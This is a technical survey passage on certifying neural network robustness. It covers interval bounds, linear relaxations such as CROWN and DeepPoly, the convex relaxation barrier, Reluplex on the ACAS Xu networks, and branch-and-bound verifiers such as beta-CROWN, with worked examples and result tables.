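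The theorem, applied to the margins of a trained classifier, gives a second network that behaves almost identically. IBP can prove almost everything about this second network that a complete verifier could prove about the original.

### What interval analysis cannot prove

Two years later, the same three researchers published a seemingly opposite result in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021). They consider three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, with the labels −1, +1 and −1, and a network that classifies an input by the sign of its output. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around all three at every radius below 1. The function 1 − |x| achieves this, and a ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute it. However, they prove that no feed-forward ReLU network of any size or shape has interval bounds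 that certify all three points at every radius below 1.

Such a network would be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity its output at −1 would be 0. By the same reasoning, its output at 1 would also be 0. A more general theorem in the paper shows that if a ReLU network takes the same value at two different points, there is always a box strictly between them whose interval bounds include that value. Here, the box lies strictly inside [−1, 1] and its bounds include 0, so IBP cannot certify the point 0 at some radius below 1.

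The two theorems are compatible because Mirman and colleagues rule out only a single network that IBP can certify at every radius below 1, while Baader and colleagues can use a different network for each radius. They fix the error δ first and then build a network to suit it. For f(x) = 1 − |x|, the smallest value within ε of the point 0 is 1 − ε, so the network's lower bound there is at least 1 − ε − δ. With δ = 0.01, IBP certifies the point 0 and the two outer points at every radius below 0.99. A smaller δ gives a different network that IBP can certify up to radius 0.999.

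The paper presents its result as an explanation for the gap between certified and standard accuracy. That seems too strong, because benchmarks fix one radius, such as 8/255, and do not require proofs up to the midpoint between differently labelled images.

Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit at a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The points are now 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly −1 or 1 at each. For any radius 0 < α ≤ 1, IBP cannot certify all the points once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 of them, however wide the network is. At α = 0.5, IBP fails with nine points. A network with one hidden layer has to add steep slopes of opposite sign to go up and down repeatedly, and these slopes cancel in the function but add up in the interval bounds. Deeper networks can avoid this by clipping between layers.

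Requiring exact bounds severely restricts the functions IBP can handle. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, show that IBP can be exact for any monotone piecewise linear function of one variable, but not for |x|. With two variables, neither IBP nor any tighter method that relaxes one neuron at a time can be exact even for max(x, y).

These impossibility proofs rely on real numbers, but a computer works with only a finite set of them. On a computer, a function can jump from negative to positive between two neighbouring numbers without being 0. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) use this finiteness in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* to prove that exact interval bounds are always possible. Their theorem covers any target function rounded to floating-point values, all boxes of inputs between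 −1 and 1, and most common activation functions, including ReLU.

Finding a network with tight bounds is hard. The construction of Baader and colleagues lays a grid over the input space, and for a CIFAR-10 picture, even two points per coordinate give 2^3072 grid points. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, prove that no efficient construction exists in general, even given a robust network to start from. If such a construction existed, interval arithmetic on the new network would quickly give the approximate range of the old one, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory, computing that range is harder than any NP-complete problem. The clipping neuron in the two-input network shows the difficulty on a small scale, because choosing its constant 2 required knowing that h1 + h2 never exceeds 2 on the square, which IBP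 had failed to prove.

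## Proof by linear relaxation

Interval arithmetic fails on the two-input network because it treats the two hidden neurons as independent. Linear relaxation preserves the link between them. It bounds each neuron above and below by straight lines, combines the lines algebraically so that terms with opposite signs can cancel, and only then computes the worst case.

### Two lines around a ReLU

A network without ReLUs would be easy to verify, because the signs of a linear function's coefficients determine where in the box the function is smallest. Linear relaxation therefore replaces each ReLU with something linear.

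Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies in [l, u]. If u ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs 0, and if l ≥ 0, it always outputs z. In both cases the neuron is linear on the interval, so replacing it with a linear function is exact. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation.

The graph of an unstable ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs to (u, u). The straight line between the two endpoints lies on or above the graph, which gives the upper bound

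ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

No lower line would do, since it has to clear both endpoints. From below, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The line is exact for negative inputs when α = 0 and for positive inputs when α = 1, but no single line is exact for both. The upper line and these two lower lines enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region that contains the graph.

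The upper line is least accurate at z = 0, where it is too high by −ul/(u − l). This error is 1 for the interval [−2, 2] and 2 for [−4, 4]. The accuracy of the relaxation therefore depends on how precisely the range of z is already known.

### From the margin back to the input

The calculation starts at the output. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons plus a constant:

m = Σ_j c_j·h_j + d

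To bound the margin m from below, we replace each h_j with its lower line if c_j is positive and its upper line if c_j is negative, since m increases with h_j in the first case and decreases in the second. This gives a lower bound on m that is linear in the inputs z_j to these neurons.

Each z_j is in turn a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier. Substituting these sums and collecting terms gives one coefficient for each neuron in that layer, and the signs of the new coefficients determine which lines to use next. The process repeats until only the network's inputs remain:

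m(x′) ≥ a·x′ + b for every x′ in the box

The last step is to minimise the right-hand side over the box. Each input moves by ε against the sign of its coefficient, so the bound is a·x + b − ε·Σ_i |a_i|.

In the two-input network, the inputs to the hidden neurons are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and both lie in [−2, 2]. The upper line on this interval is z/2 + 1. The margin is 2.5 − h1 − h2, so both coefficients are −1 and both neurons take their upper lines:

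h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1
h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1

The x2 terms cancel in the sum, so h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 and the margin is at least 0.5 − x1. On the square, this bound is smallest at x1 = 1, where it equals −0.5. That is better than the −1.5 from interval arithmetic, but it is still negative, so it does not prove robustness on this square. For a square of radius r the bound is 2.5 − 3r, so the proof works up to a radius of about 0.83, compared with 0.625 for the interval proof and a true limit of 1.25.

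The slope α plays no part here, because the calculation uses only upper lines. No choice of lower line can improve the −0.5.

When a proof fails, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) takes the input that minimises the final linear function as a candidate counterexample. The signs of the coefficients determine this input, so finding it takes no extra computation. In the two-input network, the candidate has x1 = 1 and any value of x2. The real network's margin there is 0.5, so the counterexample is spurious, and the gap of 1 between this margin and the bound of −0.5 comes entirely from the relaxation.

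### Bounds on the hidden neurons

Both lines require pre-activation bounds, an interval [l, u] that contains the neuron's input. These are easy to compute exactly in the first hidden layer, because each neuron's input is a linear function of the network's input, which ranges over a box. For deeper layers, Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, name interval arithmetic and linear propagation itself as options. Linear propagation treats each hidden neuron as the output of a smaller network and bounds it in the same way as the margin. The verifier has to work through the layers in order, since the lines in each layer depend on that layer's bounds.

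Using linear propagation throughout gives tighter bounds but takes longer. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, compare the runtime of one backward pass to that of an ordinary gradient calculation. But every hidden neuron needs its own bounds, and every pass runs back to the input, so the number of layer-by-layer steps grows with the square of the network's depth.

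As in interval arithmetic, errors accumulate with depth. A loose interval raises a neuron's upper line and can make the neuron look unstable when its input never changes sign.

### From a linear program to general software

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, started by replacing every unstable ReLU with a triangle. Finding the smallest margin then becomes a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Standard software can solve linear programs exactly, but this one has a variable for every neuron, and each image needs a separate program for each rival class, which is too slow in practice.

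Wong and Kolter used the dual, a maximisation problem that accompanies every linear program. Any permitted solution of the dual gives a valid lower bound on the minimum of the original. They proved that this dual has almost the same form as the network's gradient calculation, with one free number α between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron. A single backward pass with any values of α therefore gives a certified bound without a solver. This is the same procedure as the substitution above, and α is the slope of the lower line. Wong and Kolter set each slope to u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, and did not search for good slopes.

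Wong and Kolter used the bound to train networks as well as to verify them. For a small MNIST classifier trained this way, at a radius of 0.1, the bound failed to certify 5.82 percent of test images, and PGD found errors on 4.11 percent. For a classifier trained in the ordinary way, PGD found errors on 81.68 percent, and the bound certified no images. The Lipschitz product, which multiplies the norms of the layers, gives a slightly better bound than the relaxation on the two-input square (−0.33 against −0.5), but on deep networks Wong and Kolter found layer-by-layer bounds of that general kind many orders of magnitude worse than theirs.

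Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, dropped the requirement that the lines be parallel. Their method, CROWN, chooses the lower slope separately for each neuron to keep the approximation error small. One natural measure of that error is the area between the line αz and the ReLU:

(1 − α)·u²/2 + α·l²/2

This is smallest at α = 1 if u is larger than |l|, and at α = 0 if u is smaller. With adaptive slopes, CROWN certified radii up to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin did, an earlier method that uses parallel lines. Bounding a network with more than 10,000 neurons took about a minute on one processor core.

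CROWN also works for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, whose graph curves upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If the whole interval is positive, a tangent bounds the sigmoid from above and the chord between the endpoints bounds it from below. If the whole interval is negative, the chord is the upper bound and a tangent is the lower bound. If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the curve's left endpoint on the interval and is tangent to the curve at a positive input.

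DeepPoly, published in 2019, uses equally flexible lines but comes from abstract interpretation, a theory for analysing a program's behaviour on all its inputs at once. Its predecessor, DeepZ, required parallel lines. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that, despite their different origins, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and the dual method of Wong and Kolter all fit one scheme and differ mainly in the lines they use.

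For some years, researchers had to derive the propagation by hand for each new kind of network, and separate papers did so for residual networks, recurrent networks and transformers. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a library that automates this work. It represents a network as a computational graph, in which each node is one elementary operation and each edge carries a result to the next operation. Each type of operation needs only its own rule for drawing the bounding lines. The library starts at the output node and passes coefficients backwards. Where several later operations use the same result, it adds up the coefficients from all of them before going further back, so terms can cancel across branches of the graph. Xu and colleagues proved that the resulting bounds are sound for any such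 graph.

The design resembles automatic differentiation, which spares researchers from deriving gradients by hand. The design also extends beyond classifiers. The tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues gives rules for the sine function and for the product of two variables, so the same code can bound a neural network together with the equations of a physical system that the network controls.

The bounds from auto_LiRPA are differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in any slope would change the final bound. α-CROWN uses these gradients to improve each slope α step by step, keeping it between 0 and 1. The slopes at every step give a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

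The version of the two-input network with an extra neuron, from the previous section, shows what this can achieve. Its margin is 0.5 + ReLU(2 − h1 − h2). Since h1 + h2 is at most x1 + 2, the input to the new ReLU is at least −x1, and it is at most 2 because neither hidden neuron outputs a negative number. Its pre-activation bounds are therefore [−1, 2]. The new ReLU has a positive coefficient, so the calculation uses its lower line, and the slope now matters:

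m ≥ 0.5 + α(2 − h1 − h2) ≥ 0.5 − α·x1 ≥ 0.5 − α

| Choice of slope | α | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest area | 1 | −0.5 |
| Parallel to the upper line | 2/3 | −0.17 |
| Best possible | 0 | 0.5 |

The slope that gives the relaxation the smallest area produces the worst of the three bounds. It minimises the average error over the neuron's interval, but the proof depends on the error where the margin is smallest. Interval arithmetic gives the exact value of 0.5 for this network, so linear relaxation with a poorly chosen slope can be worse than the cruder method. Gradient steps that start at α = 1 reduce the slope, and the proof succeeds once α falls below 0.5.

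### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019, researchers had proposed many ways of drawing the lines, each somewhat better than the last. Salman and colleagues proved that all methods that relax each layer's nonlinearity separately share a limit, which for ReLU networks is the exact solution of the linear program with triangles. Tuning the slopes can bring a bound up to this limit but not past it. The limit also applies to methods that use the dual of the relaxed problem, because that dual has the same optimum. The dual of the original problem, with its ReLUs intact, had looked more promising, but it has the same optimum too.

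On the original two-input network the limit is −0.5, which the simple calculation had already reached. At the input (1, 0), both hidden neurons receive 1 and output 1, but each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5. If both output 1.5, every inequality in the linear program holds and the margin is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. The pre-activation bounds are exact in this example, so the whole error comes from treating the two neurons separately. The real network cannot produce half of the square of pairs (h1, h2) that interval arithmetic allows, but the linear program excludes only one corner, an eighth of the square's area.

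Salman and colleagues then measured the limit on trained networks. For each image, they solved two linear programs per hidden neuron to get the tightest pre-activation bounds, and one more for each rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time. For comparison, they also computed Wong and Kolter's bound and ran the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues for up to an hour per problem. The table gives some of the results, as shares of the test images, for an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

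| Training | Radius | Adversarial example found | Not certified by the exact solver | Not certified at the limit | Not certified by Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the adversarially trained network, the longer computation certified about ten percent more of the images than Wong and Kolter's quick calculation. The exact solver certified a further 27 percent, which no method that relaxes one layer at a time can certify. On the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, the limit of such methods is within three percentage points of the true error. The barrier is therefore serious for networks trained in other ways, but much less so when training has already made the relaxation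 tight. Salman and colleagues make a similar point, and add that training with even looser interval bounds had produced some of the best certified networks of the time.

A second experiment measured the largest radius that each method could certify. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, PGD found adversarial examples only at radii 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified ones. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 1.5 to 2. These figures are weaker evidence than the table because they come from ten images per dataset, and PGD may have missed closer adversarial examples, which would explain some of the gap.

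### Constraints on several neurons

Salman and colleagues suggested several ways past the barrier. One is to split unstable neurons into cases, as branch and bound does. Another is to use inequalities that each involve more than one neuron in the same layer.

A single joint inequality is enough for the two-input network:

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1

The separate upper lines gave only x1 + 2. To check the new inequality, go through the four combinations of active and inactive neurons:

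- If both neurons output zero, it reduces to 0 ≤ x1 + 1, which holds because x1 is at least −1.
- If only h1 is positive, it reduces to x2 ≤ 1.
- If only h2 is positive, it reduces to −x2 ≤ 1.
- If both are positive, the sum is 2·x1, and it reduces to x1 ≤ 1.

With this inequality, the margin is at least 2.5 − (x1 + 1) = 1.5 − x1, which is never below 0.5. The bound is exact and the proof succeeds.

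Finding such inequalities can take a lot of computation. Finding the inequality above took a small exhaustive search, but the number of cases doubles with each neuron involved. A network also has a huge number of possible groups of neurons, and each group allows many inequalities.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier without joint inequalities, still relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle bounds a neuron's output using only the weighted sum z that enters it, while a tighter relaxation uses the separate terms of that sum. In the two-input network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) can never exceed 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. For the same reason, h2 never exceeds 1 − x2. Adding the two inequalities gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so the margin is again at least 0.5. In the paper's experiments, a fast propagation method built on such inequalities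 outperformed the best possible method within the barrier.

Researchers have recently tried to use fewer joint inequalities. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, apply them to only two or three neurons at a time and use ordinary lines everywhere else. They score each unstable neuron with a rule adapted from those that branch and bound uses to choose which neuron to split, then take the highest-scoring neurons from one layer. They fix the coefficients of each joint inequality and look for the smallest constant that makes it true, bounding the expression for every combination of active and inactive neurons and keeping the loosest bound. With coefficients limited to −1, 0 and 1, there are 4 joint combinations of coefficients for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

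In a small example from the paper, the task is to prove that a network's output is never negative. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15, which is too low to prove this. Eight joint inequalities on two ReLUs raise the bound to 0.1, which is sufficient. Adding four more inequalities on another layer does not change the bound.

Shmuel and Katz tested the method inside Marabou, a verifier that splits neurons into cases when its first bounds do not settle a question. They ran it on 344 robustness questions about small fully connected MNIST networks, with a time limit of 235 minutes per question.

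| First bounds used | Questions settled |
|---|---|
| DeepPoly only | 202 |
| Joint inequalities for a few selected neurons | 301 |
| Joint inequalities for nearly all unstable neurons | 94 |

Using joint inequalities almost everywhere was worse than not using them at all, mostly because the calculation ran out of time. The exception was a network that multiplies neurons together, on which this version settled all 36 questions and the selective version settled 29. The selective version settled 99 more questions than DeepPoly overall, but 65 of those were on a single network. All the comparisons were run within Marabou, so they do not show how the method would perform against α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes with branch and bound. Shmuel and Katz used joint inequalities only for the first round of bounds and returned to DeepPoly after each case split, because recomputing them every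 time would have taken too long.

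## Proof by exhaustive search

Relaxation errors come only from unstable neurons. A verifier can eliminate such a neuron's error by splitting it into two cases, on (passing its input through) and off (outputting zero), and bounding each separately. If it splits every unstable neuron, only linear problems remain, and it can solve those exactly, which makes the verifier complete. But k unstable neurons have up to 2^k combinations of states, so a practical verifier has to resolve most of them without checking each one.

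### Why no method is fast on every network

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that verification is NP-complete by comparing it with 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but no known method finds one quickly for every formula. Such a method would also give fast methods for all other problems whose solutions are easy to check, which most researchers doubt is possible.

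The proof turns a formula into a network. Each logical variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not q" becomes 1 − q. For a clause with terms q1, q2 and q3, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

In a network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, each clause has the value 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of these values, so a network built from n clauses can output n exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier looking for a counterexample also decides whether a network can reach a given output, so a verifier that was fast on every network would solve 3-SAT quickly.

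One difficulty is that the inputs of a network are not limited to 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added neurons that were supposed to keep each input close to one of these values. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, re-examined the proof, and their expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), shows that the added neurons let through every value in between. If all inputs are 0.5, every term is 0.5 whether or not it is negated, each clause adds up to 1.5, and the network outputs n even for a formula with no solution. Sälzer and Lange instead require

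ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) = 1/2

which only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile published a repair of their own.

Sälzer and Lange also closed a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that a proposed solution is easy to check. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the solution, but did not rule out that its coordinates might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which neurons are on. With that list fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly find a matching counterexample or rule one out. The original claim was therefore correct despite the flaws in its first proof.

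The problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, and even for networks whose weights and constants take only one negative value, zero and one positive value. But if the number of ReLUs is capped at a constant, Sälzer and Lange's argument gives a polynomial-time method. The difficulty comes from the number of neurons whose state is unknown. Because the problem is NP-complete, no verifier can handle every network in polynomial time unless 3-SAT can be solved in polynomial time, but this does not imply that a trained classifier is hard to verify on a small box around one image.

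### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues introduced in the same paper, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for the neuron's input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It first looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints. Then it picks a neuron whose output is not the ReLU of its input and corrects one of the two values. This may break a linear constraint, which the simplex steps then repair.

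Reluplex can check whether the output of a small network can reach 0.5. The network has one input v between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v), whose sum is the output. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it sets the first neuron's output to 0.5, but that neuron's input is still 0. Reluplex raises that input to 0.5, which forces v to 0.5 and the second neuron's input to −0.5. The second neuron's output is already 0, which is correct for a negative input, so the search ends with a solution and no splits.

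Reluplex splits a neuron into cases only after correcting it five times. Each split tightens the bounds on other neurons, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons determined the state of all the rest.

The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, rather than an image classifier. ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Its developers had stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware, and were exploring a replacement made of 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network applies. That network receives the distance and angle to the other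 aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total and outputs a score for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Earlier tools built for neural networks had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including these:

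| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
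| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table also seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is far away and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which Reluplex reached an answer. These failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks favour repeating the previous advisory, so people still have to judge whether a property that fails was the right one to require.

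Katz and colleagues also checked robustness around five inputs. For one of them, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 4 hours at 0.1, because a larger box leaves more neurons unstable.

These proofs have two limits. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic and kept rounding errors small but did not rule out that they could affect a result, so Katz and colleagues did not claim full soundness. The properties also concern one advisory at a time, so proving them does not establish that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision.

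### One switch per neuron

Tjeng and colleagues took a different approach and wrote verification as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers for such programs have decades of work behind them. Each unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output h gets a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

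The encoding is exact because the first and third inequalities force h to be 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force h to equal z when a = 1.

A solver starts by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem back into a linear program. In the two-input network from the first section, both neurons have inputs in [−2, 2], so the last two inequalities are h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 2 − 2a. Adding them removes a and gives h ≤ z/2 + 1, the upper line of the triangle. The solver's first bound is again −0.5, with both switches at 0.75. Because 0.75 is not allowed, the solver then fixes one switch, first at 0 and then at 1.

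The speed of this search depends heavily on the bounds l and u. Tjeng and colleagues first computed each neuron's bounds with interval arithmetic, and solved a linear program for tighter ones only if the neuron still looked unstable. On one MNIST classifier, their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image and needed no search for at least half of the images. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, the average rose to 4,598 seconds. A symmetric interval always contains zero, so every neuron looks unstable.

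The following averages for MNIST classifiers at a radius of 0.1 show how far typical cases can be from the worst case.

| Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Wong and Kolter's bound, large network | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound, small network | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| On a different provable bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

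The second and third networks have the same architecture, yet one takes almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The smallest network is the slowest, although it has fewer unstable neurons than the third. Tjeng and colleagues point to a second factor, the number of rival classes that the first bounds rule out. Before the search began, those bounds eliminated about three of the nine rivals on the third network and none on the smallest.

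The largest network tested, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on Wong and Kolter's bound, had 107,496 ReLUs. The solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31 percent of the images. On small MNIST networks, the method was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that produces an adversarial example.

### Branch and bound

A mixed-integer solver works by branch and bound, a general strategy for hard optimisation problems. Most leading verifiers now use the same strategy but replace the linear programs with fast bound propagation. They keep a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original one, and repeat four steps:

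1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin.
2. If the bound is positive, the subproblem is proved and needs no further work.
3. If it is not, run the real network on the input that minimises the bound. If the network fails there, stop and report a counterexample.
4. Otherwise pick an unstable neuron, split the subproblem into the case where it is on and the case where it is off, and add both to the list.

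The property is proved when the list is empty. The subproblems form a tree, and the proof consists of its leaves.

For the two-input network, the lower bound on the margin is −0.5 before any neuron is split. Splitting the first neuron gives two cases, off and on. In the off case, h1 = 0 and the second neuron's upper line is still (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. The margin is then at least 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2, which is never below 0.5 on the square, so this case is proved.

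If the first neuron is on, h1 = x1 + x2, and the margin is at least

2.5 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2)/2 − 1 = 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2

At (1, 1) this equals −0.5, so the split has not improved the bound in this case. The real margin there is 0.5, so the verifier has found no counterexample and has to split the second neuron too. The margin is 2.5 − x1 − x2 if the second neuron is off and 2.5 − 2·x1 if it is on. Both are at least 0.5 on the square.

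| Leaf | First neuron | Second neuron | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Not split | 0.5 |
| 2 | On | Off | 0.5 |
| 3 | On | On | 0.5 |

Three leaves complete the proof, and the bound of 0.5 is exact. Solving the network by hand took four cases. Branch and bound needs one fewer because when the first neuron is off, the question is settled whatever the second neuron does. On a large network, closing a branch early can eliminate an enormous number of combinations.

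A verifier can split the input box instead of a neuron. Cutting the square at x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5 gives three strips. Each neuron's interval is narrower on a strip than on the whole square, so the margin bounds rise to about 1.17, 0.7 and 0.1 from left to right. The proof again succeeds with three pieces, although the last bound is not exact because both neurons remain unstable on the right strip. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu networks, which have five, but not image classifiers with thousands.

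### Making use of the splits

Each split adds a constraint on the inputs. For example, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 in the branch where the first neuron is off. The proof above did not use these constraints because its bounds held on the whole square, but many proofs depend on them. A linear-programming solver can add them as inequalities, but it is slow and hard to run on graphics processors. CROWN, the fast propagation method, cannot use them.

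Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with multipliers. Suppose that a larger network contains the same first neuron and that, with this neuron off, propagation gives

m ≥ 1 − x1 − x2

On the whole square, the right-hand side falls to −1 at (1, 1). But that input lies outside the branch, where x1 + x2 is never positive. For any β ≥ 0, adding β(x1 + x2) can therefore only lower the right-hand side within the branch, so the bound remains valid:

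m ≥ 1 − x1 − x2 + β(x1 + x2)

The verifier can minimise over the whole square, which is easy, and still get a bound for the branch. The bound is −1 with β = 0, 0 with β = 0.5, and 1 with β = 1, where the terms cancel. With β = 2, which is too large, the bound falls back to −1 but is still correct. β-CROWN inserts one such term for every split neuron as it propagates backwards through the layers. It then improves the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient steps.

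The multipliers also expose branches that contain no inputs. Suppose another neuron has input x1 + x2 − 1 and the verifier sets it to on while the first neuron is off. No input satisfies both x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1. With the same β for both constraints, the added terms are

β(x1 + x2) − β(x1 + x2 − 1) = β

so the bound rises without limit as β grows, and the branch closes. Plain CROWN cannot detect such branches. A search that relies on it alone is therefore incomplete, while Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete.

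For fixed pre-activation bounds, the best α and β give the same result as the linear program with triangles and split constraints. β-CROWN can do better because it can retighten the pre-activation bounds during the search, but its main advantage is speed. Wang and colleagues compared it with an older verifier that solves linear programs, using 100 robustness questions about a small CIFAR-10 network with a limit of one hour each. The older verifier averaged 2,368 seconds and about 1,000 branches, and timed out on 36 percent of the questions. β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and 208,000 branches, and timed out on 3 percent. It took roughly half a millisecond per branch, compared with more than two seconds for the older verifier. Part of this difference arises because β-CROWN bounds many branches at once on a graphics processor.

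The search also overcomes the convex relaxation barrier. On one convolutional MNIST network, CROWN certified 15.8 percent of 1,000 images, and PRIMA, a strong method based on joint inequalities, certified 59.8 percent. β-CROWN certified 72.7 percent in about seven seconds per image. No verifier could certify more than 73.2 percent, because PGD had found adversarial examples for the remaining images.

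This work led to the verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2021. Researchers have since added many improvements to it, including additional constraints and new ways of choosing splits.

### Choosing what to split

The order of the splits can greatly affect the size of the tree. BaBSR, a widely used rule, quickly estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes BaBSR's top few candidates, computes actual bounds for them and picks the best. On the CIFAR-10 network above, switching from BaBSR to FSB reduced β-CROWN's average from 510,000 branches to 208,000 and nearly halved its time.

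Li and colleagues use a counterexample-guided method that chooses which neuron to split based on the input where the current bound is lowest, since that is where the proof fails. In their example, two neurons have equal weight in the output. Neuron A has inputs in [−2, 18] and neuron B in [−4, 4], so a rule based on width would split A. But at the failing input, A receives 8 and its upper line allows 9, an error of 1. B receives 0 and its upper line allows 2, an error of 2. Splitting B therefore removes twice as much of the error that blocks the proof. Li and colleagues built the rule into α,β-CROWN and report smaller trees and shorter times on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

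Ren and colleagues instead reduce the number of bounds that a verifier computes along each path of the tree. They found that in α,β-CROWN's trees, the bound rose or stayed the same in at least 96.6 percent of the steps from a subproblem to one of its cases. The subproblems along a path are therefore almost sorted, with unproved ones before proved ones. Their verifier jumps ahead on the path by splitting several neurons at once, then searches for the point where the proof first succeeds. On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 questions, this reduced the average time by 17 to 30 percent.

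### Cutting planes

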